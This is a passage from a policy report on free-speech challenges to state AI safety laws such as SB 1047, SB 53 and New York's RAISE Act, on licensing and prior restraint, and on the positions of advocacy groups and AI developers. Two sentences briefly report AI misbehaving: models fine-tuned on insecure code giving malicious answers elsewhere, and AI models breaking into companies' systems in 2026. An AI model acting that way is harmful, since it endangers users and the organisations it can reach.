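The evidence that these arguments changed a bill is strongest for the narrowing of the shutdown duty in June 2024. Open-source developers objected, and the committee described their "constant consternation" and then rewrote the definition to address it. But much of the objection was practical, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. SB 53 dropped the duty entirely, which is harder to attribute to open source. The expert group had recommended disclosure, and a shutdown requirement had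 little place in a bill that no longer made developers prevent harm.

No public document links the removal of the release ban to the claim that it was a prior restraint. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it instead praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains the later cuts to SB 53 in general terms, saying that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made reports on models used inside a company confidential. Three trade groups that still wanted changes wrote about trade secrets, fines, deadlines and whistleblowers, and asked legislators to clarify how the bill treated open-source models. They made no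 free-speech claim, although one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had made such claims with NetChoice in the Florida and Texas social media cases before the Supreme Court.

Two of SB 53's limits resemble speech protections. Legislators narrowed the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. They also excluded harm caused by information that a model's users could find elsewhere. But fraud law commonly protects honest mistakes, and the second limit follows the marginal-risk reasoning the expert group had endorsed. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, and the Assembly committee worried in 2024 that it would give AI models some of the protection that Section 230 gives websites.

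There is no evidence of a rights argument in the case of the RAISE Act. Hochul presented the amended law as a common standard with California. She had political reasons to choose a version that another large state had already adopted, because the industry had lobbied for changes and President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws about a week before she signed.

Legislators' choice to require disclosure is evidence that free-speech law did not drive these bills. SB 1047's duties to secure a model and to be able to shut it down regulated conduct. SB 53 makes companies write risk reports, which are much easier to challenge as compelled speech. Legislators who mainly feared a First Amendment lawsuit would have had reason to keep the security and shutdown duties and drop the reporting ones.

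### Licensing and prior restraint

The claim of prior restraint is stronger against a licensing system, which SB 1047 did not create. A developer would need the government's approval before training or releasing a model, as a drug maker needs approval before selling a drug. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak, because an official can suppress an idea before the public hears it. If releasing a model is speech, a license resembles the export permits that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s.

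The Assembly committee denied in June 2024 that SB 1047 was a licensing scheme. No official had to approve a release, but the bill at that point would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. By August it only required them to hire an auditor.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend licensing against this objection. Like Rozenshtein, they doubt that model weights are speech. Even if weights are speech, they argue, courts allow an administrative licensing scheme that has four safeguards:

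1. clear standards for granting or refusing a license;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

An agency could meet these conditions by publishing a list of the dangerous abilities it tests for, ruling within a fixed number of weeks and defending any refusal in court. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which came without published criteria, would probably have failed the first condition.

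Mark and Scher add that a content-neutral scheme would not need the safeguards. Critics can answer that a language model mostly produces text, so testing its behavior means testing the content of that text. Training can also have unexpected effects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Training a model to pass a government test might therefore change its answers on other subjects, including politics.

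Mark and Scher reply that a test for help with biological weapons targets dangerous conduct, and they distinguish it from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They accept, however, that a court might call the test content-based and apply strict scrutiny. In that case they would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proving that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect because the justices stressed that the law did not restrict independent advocacy, and a developer who publishes model weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group.

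Mark and Scher think a plan to classify AI research as secret would be harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Mark and Scher wrote before AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Those incidents give the government better evidence about hacking, but not about harm on the scale of a hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher expect slow federal rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment.

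### Transparency as the compromise, and the attack on it

Disclosure has become the usual compromise. California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have transparency laws, and a bipartisan group in the House has proposed federal disclosure rules for training data.

xAI's appeal over California's training-data law now threatens that compromise. Sokhansanj and Arnold think that judges may be drawing an unstated line between facts about how a product works, which they tend to accept, and statements that the product is harmful, which they distrust. SB 53 requires both. A company would not have to win its case to have an effect. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could pause and restart such laws unpredictably while models grow more capable.

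The free-speech argument had little visible effect on the drafting of these laws, but it could still weaken them in court. If it succeeds, legislators will have to choose between voluntary disclosure and direct duties like those in SB 1047.

### Where civil-liberties groups stand

Among the main free-speech and digital-rights groups, only EFF had a listed position, "Support If Amended", on SB 1047 when the Assembly committee considered it in June 2024. None of the groups below appeared on the committee's lists for or against SB 53 in September 2025. They have expressed their views on safety laws mostly in other disputes.

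The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that began by defending students and professors, is the most opposed to regulation. In its brief against California's content-moderation reporting requirement, FIRE (2024) argued that the First Amendment treats compelled speech as censorship. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), it wrote that broad AI bills raise serious constitutional concerns, particularly if they compel disclosures or interfere with design choices. It prefers existing laws on fraud and defamation, and narrow new ones where there are real gaps. It did not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but its objection to compelled disclosure would apply to both.

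EFF also fought the content-moderation reports, asking for strict scrutiny because the reports intruded on editorial decisions (EFF, 2024). It later compared limits on access to AI models with the old encryption controls. But it was ready to support an amended SB 1047, which shows that it does not treat every duty on AI developers as censorship.

The Knight First Amendment Institute is closer to the regulators' position. It supported California against xAI by arguing that people need accurate product information, an argument that applies better to the factual parts of SB 53 than to the forecasts of catastrophe.

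The Center for Democracy and Technology has defended open-weight models against export controls, a position close to Mozilla's in the dispute over SB 1047. But it also opposed the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws.

### The developers that backed safety laws

Some AI companies have supported the laws that others attack. After SB 1047 was amended in August 2024, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 outright, arguing that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in December 2025 it joined Anthropic in supporting the RAISE Act.

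Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It feared that without a law, competition would push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for its position, since a law that matched its existing practices would cost it little and bind its rivals.

Elon Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have allowed the state to keep a dangerous model off the market. Sixteen months later, his company xAI sued the state over a requirement to summarize its training data.
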